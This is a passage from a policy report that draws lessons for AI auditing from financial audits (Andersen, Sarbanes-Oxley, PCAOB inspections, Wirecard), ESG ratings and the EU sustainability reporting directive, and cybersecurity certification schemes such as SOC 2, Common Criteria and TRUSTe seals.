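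Andersen's independence from Enron failed in two ways. First, its Houston office depended heavily on Enron for income, and the firm had also taken over Enron's internal audit, so it was partly checking its own work. Second, Carl Bass, one of the Andersen specialists who ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's transactions, and Andersen took him off Enron work after Enron complained. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Demetrios Logothetis recalled the common verdict that Andersen's local offices had become too independent for its leaders to enforce standards, even when people in the firm knew the right answer. Another layer of review would hardly have helped Enron's investors, because Andersen had already overridden a reviewer who objected.

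A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients. The risk of losing clients, which gatekeeper theory relies on to deter misconduct, had not kept Andersen honest.

### What Congress changed

American accountants largely supervised one another until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act gave the job to a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Logothetis now chairs. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, oversees the board. Public companies and broker-dealers fund it through a levy, so its inspectors don't depend on fees from the firms they inspect. The SEC set the levy at $306 million for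 2026, according to CFO Dive.

Congress also banned auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and internal audit. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and sets its pay, whereas before, the managers who prepared the accounts often did. But the company being audited still pays the auditor.

### Section 404

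The most disputed part of the Act was Section 404, which requires managers to assess their company's internal controls each year and requires the company's auditor to give an opinion on them. Internal controls are procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment may not also enter the supplier's bank details.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the best available test of procedural growth. Congress added an audit of a company's processes to the existing audit of its figures, and the same firm sold the company both. Other firms could compete for the new work only if the company changed its auditor for both audits.

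The PCAOB set out how to do the new audit in Auditing Standard No. 2, adopted in 2004. Auditors had to judge both the company's controls and the managers' assessment of them. Every year they had to follow each major type of transaction through the company's systems from start to finish. They had to gather most of the important evidence themselves, even if the company's internal auditors had just tested the same control, and they could make little use of what they had learned the year before.

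Audit fees rose immediately. *SOX Section 404 Material Weakness Disclosures and Audit Fees* (Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) found that average fees at 660 manufacturing companies were 86 per cent higher in 2004 than in 2003. Part of the increase paid for extra hours, and part may have been a higher price per hour, because thousands of companies suddenly wanted the same experienced staff. Financial Executives International, an association of finance executives whose companies bore these costs, surveyed 217 mostly large companies and put the average first-year cost of compliance at $4.36 million. Less than a third of that went to the auditor. The rest paid for employees' time, consultants and software, so companies spent more on preparing for the audit than on the audit itself.

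Companies complained that auditors were testing controls too minor to affect the accounts. The PCAOB partly agreed. It reported in November 2005 that many first-year audits had been less efficient than it intended, because auditors had often failed to combine the audit of internal controls with the audit of the financial statements, or to concentrate on the riskiest areas. It also cited tight deadlines and a shortage of staff.

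The episode shows that a rule can produce a great deal of low-value checking, but it doesn't show why auditors did so much of it, because several motives would have led to the same extra tests. Auditors earned more from longer work. A few years after Andersen's collapse, they also feared a new inspector and lawsuits, and they were following a standard that required most of what they did.

### The shorter standard

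In 2007 the PCAOB replaced the standard with Auditing Standard No. 5. Auditors no longer had to give an opinion on the managers' assessment. They were to start from the accounts, identify where a serious misstatement could arise, and test the controls that guarded against it. They could rely more on other people's work and on knowledge from earlier years, and do less at small and simple companies.

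Costs then fell, but not to where they had been before 2004. An SEC staff study in 2009 found that the average cost of complying with Section 404 fell about 19 per cent after the reforms, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Companies were also getting better at the work, so the new standard does not account for the whole saving. *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing* (Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon, 2010) found that audit fees followed each client's risk of fraud more closely under the new standard than before, which suggests that auditors cut work where it was least useful.

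Some auditors may have cut too much work. In 2012 the PCAOB reported on 309 combined audits that it had inspected two years earlier. In 46 of them, or 15 per cent, the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion on the controls, and in 39 of those 46 it also had too little for its opinion on the accounts. There is no comparable figure from the years of the old standard, so the shorter standard may not be the cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all the audit hours a reform removes were unnecessary.

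### Companies just above and below the line

Fee increases alone can't show whether Section 404 was worth its cost, so *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev 2010) compares companies just above and below a size cutoff. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay complying, while slightly larger ones had to start in late 2004. A company with $70 million of such shares is otherwise much like one with $80 million, so if their fees or share prices diverge when the rule takes effect, the rule is probably the cause. Some companies deliberately stayed below the cutoff, which would bias the comparison, so Iliev also used their size from before the cutoff mattered.

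Audit fees roughly doubled at the companies that had to comply. As Congress wanted, their reported earnings became more conservative: managers made less use of accounting judgements that make profits look higher. But the market value of these companies fell relative to that of companies that could delay compliance, so investors apparently thought the improvement cost more than it was worth.

Iliev's design is stronger than any before-and-after comparison, but its result applies to small companies in the first years of Auditing Standard No. 2, the more expensive regime. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small company as for a large one. A company's share price also reflects what its own shareholders gain or lose. If Section 404 made investors trust the accounts of all American companies a little more, comparing two groups of companies in the same market would miss most of that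 benefit.

Later research on exempt companies is more favourable to the audits. In 2010, Congress permanently excused companies below the $75 million line from the auditor's part of Section 404, although their managers still had to assess the controls. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of these companies reported sound controls when they probably had serious weaknesses, which they left unrepaired. They put the resulting loss of earnings at $719 million, and estimated that share prices were slow to reflect a further $935 million of bad news. The last two figures are less certain than the fee savings because they depend on inferring hidden weaknesses from the record of companies whose controls were audited. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009),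 in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies near the line invested less and paid out more cash, apparently to stay small.

Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Act in *SOX after Ten Years*. They concluded that its direct costs were substantial, fell most heavily on smaller companies and declined over time. The quality of financial reporting appeared to have risen, but the research linking that improvement to the Act was weak, and the evidence on the Act's overall effect on welfare was inconclusive. Researchers had a decade of data on thousands of companies and a convenient size threshold for comparing them. Since the question remained open even with that evidence, it is not obvious whether a new audit requirement for AI would be worth its cost.

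The Center for Audit Quality, the trade body for American public-company auditors, opposed the permanent exemption when Congress was considering it. It argued that people who invest in small companies deserve the same protection as other investors. It defended the auditor's check again in 2019, when the SEC proposed a wider exemption, which the SEC adopted the next year. The trade body's members stood to lose fees. But the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members bear those fees as shareholders, also opposed the 2010 exemption, so the auditors' argument can't have been only self-serving.

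### What the inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors review the files of selected audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The most-quoted figure is the share of these audits where the auditor lacked enough evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reported the latest rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
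|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The share of audits with problems is higher when smaller firms are included. The PCAOB found problems in 39 per cent of all the audits it inspected in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

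Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the sample behind these rates is not typical. A deficiency also concerns the auditor's evidence, and the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that it does not necessarily mean the company's figures were wrong. The rates therefore don't show that a third of BDO's clients published false accounts. The Center for Audit Quality, whose members have an interest in softening bad results, adds that results may not be comparable between firms or years. This is correct, and it applies equally to good results.

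In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, asked whether the strong 2025 results reflected better auditing or more lenient inspections. The earlier trend suggested a Big Four deficiency rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and Kramer estimated a one in 14,000 probability that chance explained the drop from 20 to 8 per cent. The PCAOB had published a report in 2025 explaining that year's smaller improvement, but it offered no such explanation in 2026. The SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Kramer also noticed that the board had dated the four firms' reports on a single day in 2025 but over nine weeks in 2026, and he suspected that some firms had persuaded it to remove findings.

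Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The odds also hold only if inspectors picked similar audits in both years, which they may not have. BDO and Grant Thornton improved sharply too, which counts against the idea that the board favoured the Big Four, but not against a general softening. The rate alone isn't enough to settle the question, but a new team could settle it by re-examining a sample of the 2025 files without seeing the first team's conclusions.

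### Do inspections encourage box-ticking?

PCAOB inspectors mainly examine the auditor's file. This is not a true backcheck, in which a second auditor would count the same stock in the same warehouse. An auditor who did good work but recorded it badly can fail an inspection, so auditors have a strong reason to write everything down.

*PCAOB Inspections* (2019) drew on 55 surveys and 20 interviews with auditors between 2012 and 2017. The auditors believed that inspections had improved audits, but that passing had become too important. Firms managed the impression they made on inspectors, documented too much and thought less critically, they said, habits the paper calls "functionally stupid". RSM, an audit firm, made a similar complaint in a letter to the PCAOB in May 2026. It asked inspectors to look at auditors' judgement in critical areas and not just at "documentation formalities or minor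 technical departures", as Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported.

The profession defended Section 404, a procedure its clients pay for, while RSM objected to procedure that falls on audit firms themselves. Firms naturally want less inspection, but we would also expect this pattern if fees influence which procedures auditors consider worthwhile. An auditor could still sincerely hold both views.

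*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* surveyed 170 audit inspectors in 20 countries, who believed that their work had improved audits in ways ranging from better documentation to the removal of partners. Some also thought that auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about raising quality, which suggests that clients resist paying for unnecessary work in ordinary audits.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examined what auditors did after inspectors found many faults in their work. The auditors became more likely to criticise the controls of clients whose accounts contained errors, and they charged more. Inspections therefore seem to have made auditors less lenient where leniency mattered, and audits more expensive. These findings are compatible with the complaint about paperwork, because an auditor can do more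 useful checking and more useless documentation in the same year.

### The board in late 2026

The PCAOB is moving towards lighter rules, and its resources are shrinking. The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362 million, and the board has approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The board brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*).

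It has also revised QC 1000, a 2024 standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work. Some of those affected had told the board that parts of the standard cost more than expected and might not improve audits. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping several requirements, including one that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It voted to ease the standard in September (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes in early November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). Because the board acted before anyone had applied the standard in full, there is no evidence yet of whether the original version would have been wasteful.

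Inspections are changing too. Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and to use individual audit files mainly to confirm how the system works in practice. Logothetis says the present method infers too much about a firm from a small and unrepresentative set of audits. That criticism is fair, but a system can look sound on paper and fail in use. In one of the speech's examples, the auditor of the cable company Adelphia, which collapsed in the early 2000s, had a system that flagged the audit as risky and assigned a special review partner. The SEC alleged that this made no effective difference to the outcome. An inspector who examined only the system would have seen both safeguards without learning whether they worked. File reviews therefore remain important, and Logothetis says they will continue and may even increase in number.

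### Wirecard

Auditors also remained lenient in Europe after governments tightened audit rules in 2006 and 2014. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about ten years. For part of that time, EY accepted documents from a trustee who supposedly held the money instead of getting confirmation directly from the bank. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years.

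It is hard to tell from outside whether EY was lenient, careless or deceived by a determined fraud. A letter to the right bank, which auditors had known how to send for generations, could have exposed Wirecard, but additional general procedures would not have.

### What carries over to AI

Clients pay their auditors in AI auditing, as they do in financial auditing, and a rule requiring companies to buy an audit of their processes could raise fees as happened in 2004. The increase would burden small developers most. Ferrand, which has sixty people, resembles the companies just above Iliev's threshold because preparing policies and records costs it nearly as much as it would cost a company ten times its size. The replacement of Auditing Standard No. 2 suggests that regulators can cut such costs later by directing auditors to the largest risks, provided someone keeps checking whether the remaining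 work is enough.

Rules on auditor independence would also carry over to AI, but some proposals don't account for them. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, use financial auditing as a model for compulsory AI audits under government oversight. In their example, an insurer's AI system overcharges some neighbourhoods because it relies on outdated data. The auditor finds the cause, plans the remedy, introduces controls into the insurer's systems and monitors compliance in later audits. An audit should find the cause, but an American accountant who designed a client's controls and then audited them would break the independence rules. Andersen's internal audit work at Enron illustrates why the rules forbid this. Brundage and colleagues also draw on financial auditing and recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB, but they would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait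 before moving between audit jobs and the industry.

Other features of financial auditing have no counterpart in AI. Financial auditors can compare a company's records with those of its bank, customers and suppliers, who have no reason to make the same error. No outside party keeps a comparable record of how fair Ferrand's rankings are. Accountants also agree in detail on what correct accounts look like, while experts still disagree about how to measure many of the risks of an AI system.

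False accounts tend to be discovered eventually, because a company that has reported cash it doesn't have will at some point need to spend it. Investors who lost money can then sue, using the fall in the share price to measure the damage. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, may never learn that Ferrand's software was at fault.

A financial audit covers a completed year, whose figures no longer change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose that each finding include the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply. An annual AI audit modeled on financial audits would be out of date for most of the year.

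AI auditors have one advantage over financial auditors: their tests can be repeated if the developer keeps an exact copy of the system it submitted. A second auditor of a hiring system, for example, can run the same ten thousand résumés through that copy and count the results again. Nobody can rerun a company's financial year, which is partly why PCAOB inspectors have to rely on the auditor's file.

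## What did ESG ratings and sustainability assurance show?

Several firms score the same companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, so investors can easily get a second opinion. Comparing the scores gives a rough idea of how reliable each is, much as a second auditor could check the first by rerunning a test of Ferrand's software.

An ESG rating scores how well a company handles matters such as its emissions, its treatment of workers and the oversight of its managers. Raters calculate it from dozens or hundreds of indicators and sell it mostly to investors. In sustainability assurance, a company reports on its own performance and hires an outside firm to state whether the report meets the reporting standards. Because assurance covers the report rather than the performance itself, a heavy polluter that reports its pollution accurately should get a poor rating and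 a clean assurance opinion.

### Six ratings of the same companies

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six leading ESG raters gave to 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. A company in the top tenth with one ESG rater could be below average with another.

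To find out why, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety, and estimated how much each category counted towards each rater's overall score. They then divided the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Two raters cover the same topic with different indicators | 56% |
| Scope | One rater covers a topic that the other leaves out | 38% |
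| Weight | Two raters give the same topic different importance | 6% |

For example, one rater might judge labour practices by how many employees leave each year, and another by how many sue. A shop that hires students for the summer would do badly on the first measure and perhaps well on the second. How much of the disagreement between raters is attributed to measurement, scope or weights depends on the method of calculation. An alternative method made scope as important as measurement, but weights mattered little under both.

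Raters also seem to form a general impression of a company. A company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in the others, and this effect explained 15 per cent of the variation in category scores.

The rated companies do not pay for these ratings, so opinion shopping cannot explain the disagreement. Honest raters can still reach very different results if they have not agreed on what to measure. Two AI auditors who disagree about the same system may also be measuring different things, even if neither is lenient.

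### Why more indicators need not help

Moody's ESG used 38 indicators, Sustainalytics 163 and Refinitiv 282. Moody's ESG and Sustainalytics agreed most closely, although we would expect the two raters with the most indicators to do so if extra indicators brought raters closer to the truth. Six raters are too few to prove anything, and two raters can agree but both be wrong. Still, some of the extra data clearly had little effect. For instance, three raters collected information on environmental fines, which had no detectable influence on their overall scores.

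Adding indicators can make a rating worse, as an invented example shows. Company A has two serious injuries a year for every thousand workers, and Company B has eight. A rater who subtracts ten points from 100 for each of these injuries gives A 80 and B 20. The rater then adds nine indicators, each worth 100 if the company has a particular document, such as a safety policy or a training manual, and 0 otherwise. B has a large compliance department and all nine documents, while A has three. The average of the ten indicators is 38 for A and 92 for B, so B is rated much safer despite its higher injury rate.

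More measurements help when each one measures the right thing and their errors are unrelated. If nine inspectors visit a factory separately and each is typically wrong by 12 points in either direction, their average will typically be wrong by only 4, because the errors partly cancel. The nine documents all measure much the same thing, which is whether the company has a compliance department, so their errors don't cancel in the same way.

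*ESG Ratings Management* studied what companies do when a rater lets them take part in the rating process. The companies influenced their ratings, but the study found no evidence that the performance they reported led to real changes in behaviour. It judged the improvements cosmetic, which Edelman would call symbolic compliance.

### When the rater has something else to sell

In 2019 the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P each bought an ESG rater. Companies pay for their own credit ratings, so the purchases gave the two ESG raters a reason to please companies that had never paid them. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) used more than 25,000 ratings to compare the new owners' existing credit clients with other companies before and after the purchases.

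The clients' ESG ratings rose by about 17 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. That is a modest rise, equal to 3.4 points if the standard deviation were 20 points. It was larger for companies that did more business with the parent, and smaller for those with more transparent ESG reporting, where outsiders could more easily spot an inflated score. The clients later issued more green bonds, and the agencies kept more of the clients' credit rating business.

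The new ratings became worse at predicting later ESG news about the companies, which makes favouritism more likely. If the credit analysts had simply been passing on accurate information about clients they knew well, the predictions should have improved.

Shared ownership seems to have a similar effect. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* found that when a company and a rater gained a major shareholder in common, that rater upgraded the company while other raters left their scores unchanged.

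Even a rater that depends only on investors has a reason to distort its scores, because investors like scores that predict stock returns. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself*, compared two copies of Refinitiv's scores for the same companies and years (2011 to 2017). They downloaded one in 2018 and the other in 2020, after Refinitiv had changed its method and recalculated the old scores. The median score was 18 per cent lower in the second copy, and only 70 per cent of the top tenth was the same in both copies.

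Companies with high environmental and social ratings in the original scores did not go on to earn better stock returns. Those that rated highly in the rewritten scores did, by almost one percentage point a year for each standard deviation of the score. No investor could have earned that return, because the rewritten scores did not exist at the time.

Refinitiv had announced this change, and part of it sounds reasonable, such as giving zero instead of half marks to companies that did not report a figure. But Refinitiv also kept altering old scores without announcing it. In six weeks in early 2021, 86 per cent of them changed, although Refinitiv had altered the underlying data for only 6 per cent of companies. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner infer from the pattern of changes that Refinitiv wanted a stronger link between its scores and returns, but they have no direct evidence of its reasons. In January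 2021 Refinitiv began to offer the scores as they stood before revision, for an additional subscription.

It is unclear whether ESG ratings predict returns. Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025) found very little evidence of a link in data on more than 16,000 stocks and seven raters, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) believe the scores contain a signal about returns.

### A reporting law that grew and shrank

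The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), adopted in 2022, made sustainability assurance mandatory. It covered 42,500 companies, according to a European Commission figure cited in Accountancy Europe's *Views on CSRD scope reduction* (2025). The reporting standards contained more than a thousand datapoints (individual facts or figures, such as tonnes of a pollutant), although companies could omit many that did not matter to their business. In its 2021 proposal for the law, the Commission expected companies to spend €1.2 billion on preparations and €3.6 billion a year after that.

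Companies also had to buy limited assurance, in which an auditor checks enough to say that it found nothing to suggest the report is wrong. The EU intended to move later to reasonable assurance, the more thorough level used in financial audits.

WAE (2025), an advocacy group that supports the directive, cited a survey of 300 people in which 80 per cent of the French companies concerned were satisfied with the directive. But the companies complained of too many datapoints and excessive pressure from the audit. These complaints are more informative than the satisfaction figure because they did not help WAE's case.

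In February 2025, before most of these companies had published their first report, the Commission proposed a package of cuts called Omnibus I. The final version took effect on 18 March 2026, and governments have until March 2027 to write it into national law. It limits the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. The original proposal, with a lower turnover threshold, would already have removed 80 per cent of the companies from the directive's scope.

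The companies still covered will have less to report. In July 2026 the Commission adopted shorter standards, which cut mandatory datapoints by over 60 per cent and total datapoints by over 70 per cent (EUbusiness, *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses*, 2026). The standards entered into force on 10 November and apply to financial years from 2027 (XBRL, *Revised ESRS become law*). The EU has also dropped the option of reasonable assurance. It has yet to settle what limited assurance involves, and a consultation on the draft standard runs until 18 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards*, 2026).

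The Commission expects the shorter standards to reduce each company's reporting costs by more than 30 per cent, about half the percentage cut in mandatory datapoints. A company that reports 300 figures still needs staff, software and an auditor, and the deleted datapoints may have been cheap to report. A much shorter auditing standard for Section 404 likewise left most of the cost to American companies in place.

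The cuts don't prove that the original requirements were wasteful. Lawmakers made the cuts too early to learn which datapoints investors used, and they may have heard mainly from one side. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), written for the campaign group Transparency International EU, examined lawmakers' meeting records and found that large companies and companies with American links were over-represented in consultations that were often held behind closed doors.

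### What the accountants defended

Firms mostly did not fight to keep the datapoints, even though they earn more from longer procedures. Accountancy Europe, which represents the profession's national bodies, supported simplification from the start. In its first response to the cuts (Accountancy Europe, 2025), it pointed out that it had repeatedly complained about how detailed the standards were. It also accepted that the EU should reconsider reasonable assurance, even though that level of assurance would have meant more work for its members.

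It objected much more to the removal of companies from the directive's scope. It warned that the thresholds then being discussed would leave a third of member states with fewer than ten companies covered. When lawmakers reached a deal that December, Accountancy Europe regretted the narrower scope but welcomed the simpler standards in its *Political compromise on sustainability omnibus proposal* (2025). In the PIE Auditors Platform's *Postulates of audit firms*, thirteen Polish audit firms similarly supported simpler rules while stressing the importance of the reporting itself.

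Accountants' revenue gives them a reason for these priorities. If the law exempts 80 per cent of the companies, accountants lose about 80 per cent of their compulsory clients. If it instead shortens each report, and fees fall in line with reporting costs, they lose about 30 per cent of their fees. So the industry may gain more from having many companies subject to the rules than from long procedures. But an accountant who cared only about good information could have taken the same position, since short reports from many companies may be more useful than long ones from a few. Auditors also have a reason of their own to want clear and simple requirements, because vague or very detailed ones are harder to audit.

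Accountancy Europe was less keen on rules that would limit auditors' procedures. In *Views on sustainability assurance* (2025), it asked the Commission to set principles rather than "prescriptive procedures or rules", so that auditors could adapt their work to each company's risks. That is a sound reason, but this approach also lets auditors decide how much work is enough. BusinessEurope (2025), the employers' federation, wanted a common EU standard for limited assurance as soon as possible, to keep the requirements manageable. So businesses that were lobbying for less regulation still wanted a rule to limit auditors' work.

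Critics also feared that the remaining checks would be too lenient. DeSmog's *Overhauled EU Climate Law Faces New Threat from Consultancy Giants* (2025) warned that the Big Four could allow companies to present themselves as greener than they are. The experience of ESG ratings makes this prediction plausible, but few audits had been done under the directive to test it.

Investors, who use the reports and do not sell assurance, defended the directive too. A joint statement coordinated by Eurosif, a sustainable investment association, and several other groups called for the EU to keep covering companies with 500 or more employees, and to keep requiring companies to report both how environmental and social problems affect their business and how their business affects the world. According to IPE, PensionsEurope, which represents pension funds, warned that its members would have to replace missing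 reports with estimates, at higher cost, and depend more on large data providers from outside Europe. If that is right, cutting the reports will move some of the work from auditors to ESG data firms, which investors will have to pay.

### Separating ratings from consulting

The EU chose a different remedy for raters. Since July 2026, its regulation on ESG rating providers has required them to obtain authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority. A company that issues ESG ratings may not also sell consulting, credit ratings or audits, but another company in the same group may.

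The proposal for this law cited the findings of Li and colleagues, but the final rule may not solve the problem they found. Moody's and S&P had bought their ESG raters as subsidiaries, and the pressure to favour credit clients came from the parent companies. Moving two services into separate companies does not remove that pressure if the same shareholders profit from both. The regulation also requires raters to manage conflicts of interest, and how strictly the regulator enforces this requirement may matter more than separating the services.

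Raters must also disclose their methods, including the weights of the environmental, social and governance parts in any overall score. Investors may find this useful, but *Aggregate Confusion* found that differences in weights caused only 6 per cent of the disagreement between raters. The regulation does not require raters to use the same method. Berg, Jay and colleagues argue that standardising the ratings would be a mistake because it would entrench an imperfect measure and discourage improvements to it. Five months of ratings under the new rules is too little to tell whether raters now treat their sister companies' clients the same as the other companies they rate.

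### Where the comparison with AI stops

ESG raters can't check their ratings against an agreed result, because people disagree about what a good company does. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, eventually learn which borrowers failed to repay. Assessments of some AI risks have the same problem as ESG ratings. Experts use conflicting definitions of fairness, for example, and an estimate of how likely a developer is to lose control of a future model is very hard to confirm or refute.

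For other AI risks, auditors can measure results, such as how many rankings change in Ferrand's résumé test or whether a model breaks into a test network. They could compare these results case by case, which would let them resolve disagreements more easily than ESG raters can.

Even an agreed measure depends on accurate records. Everyone counts carbon emissions in tonnes, but Berg, Fabisik and Sautner found that in a little over a year, revisions to Refinitiv's data raised the total direct emissions of the companies in their sample for 2011 to 2017 from 24.4 billion tonnes to 31 billion. An AI auditor can also spoil a good measurement by averaging it with weaker ones. If Ferrand's auditor combined the résumé test with marks for policies and staff training, Ferrand could raise its overall score by writing more policies, without making its rankings less biased.

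## What did cybersecurity certification show?

Unlike ESG ratings, security certificates can be tested against real attacks. Criminals attack certified companies too, and some attacks become public, so outsiders can occasionally compare an assessor's conclusion with what an intruder managed to do.

### What each scheme tells the customer

Before an employer uploads thousands of résumés to Ferrand's servers, it will probably ask for proof that the data will be safe. Four well-known schemes offer such proof for different kinds of seller.

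| Scheme | Who wrote the criteria | Who chooses the assessor | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The American accountants' professional body | The company | A detailed report, usually in confidence |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | International standards bodies | The company | A certificate with its scope and dates |
| PCI DSS | The payment card companies | The retailer, from an approved list | Shoppers see nothing; the retailer's bank gets a statement |
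| Common Criteria | A group of governments | The manufacturer, from licensed laboratories | A public certificate and a summary of the evaluation |

In all four, the company under examination chooses the assessor and pays the fee.

A SOC 2 report is the most informative of these documents, because the accountant describes the tests and lists the controls that failed. Only a licensed accounting firm can sign one, and only readers who know enough about the service may receive it. Strictly speaking, no company passes a SOC 2 examination. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations, although software vendors promise it in their advertising.

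ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, as ISO/IEC 42001 does for an AI management system. A company seeking certification decides which part of its business the certificate covers, assesses its own risks, and can leave out any of the 93 controls listed in the standard if it justifies the omission. Customers can't tell from the certificate alone which risks the company chose to accept.

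PCI DSS is the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards. Large retailers hire an approved assessor every year, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire about themselves.

The Common Criteria apply to products, such as operating systems and smartcards. The manufacturer writes a document stating which threats its product resists, a laboratory checks those claims, and a government body issues the certificate. The traditional levels, from 1 to 7, measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed its users were not hostile, so the certificate gave little assurance to a buyer who planned to connect it to the internet.

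### Shopping for an easy laboratory

In the 1980s the American government evaluated the security of products itself. European governments later handed the work to commercial laboratories paid by the manufacturers, and the Common Criteria kept that arrangement. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2001 that this would lead manufacturers to shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. Governments could withdraw a careless laboratory's licence, but Anderson doubted that this threat would outweigh the commercial pressure.

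This is an expert's account of the incentives and does not measure how often manufacturers chose a laboratory for its leniency. But Anderson helped document one case in which the Common Criteria label meant little. In 2008, he, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch examined two models of the keypads on which British shoppers typed their PINs. One let an attacker record card details and PINs by pushing a bent paperclip through a hole in the casing. The banking industry had described the keypads as "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, which few shopkeepers would have distinguished from "certified". GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the British scheme, had never certified them. A laboratory had evaluated them outside the scheme, and its report was secret.

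The American authorities later stopped relying on the levels. They wrote standard requirements for each type of product and specified the tests every laboratory has to run. Manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratory, but it has less room to be lenient.

### A seal that untrustworthy websites wanted

Leniency also affects who applies for a certificate. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman studied the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves.

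Edelman compared sites that carried a seal with sites that didn't, among about half a million of the most visited websites. He judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose computers visited the sites automatically. The computers gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. They also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and checked for spyware. Signing up at one certified site, which promised free gifts, led to 485 emails a week.

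| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. The TRUSTe seal was more common among untrustworthy sites. About 38 of every 10,000 had it, compared with about 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites. The difference shrank but remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. Sites with something to hide had more to gain from a seal, and seals were easy to get, so the difference could arise without the seal making any site worse.

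The seal also became a less reliable sign of trustworthiness over time. SiteAdvisor later found none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. By then, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints in about three years and had not required any member to change anything as a result.

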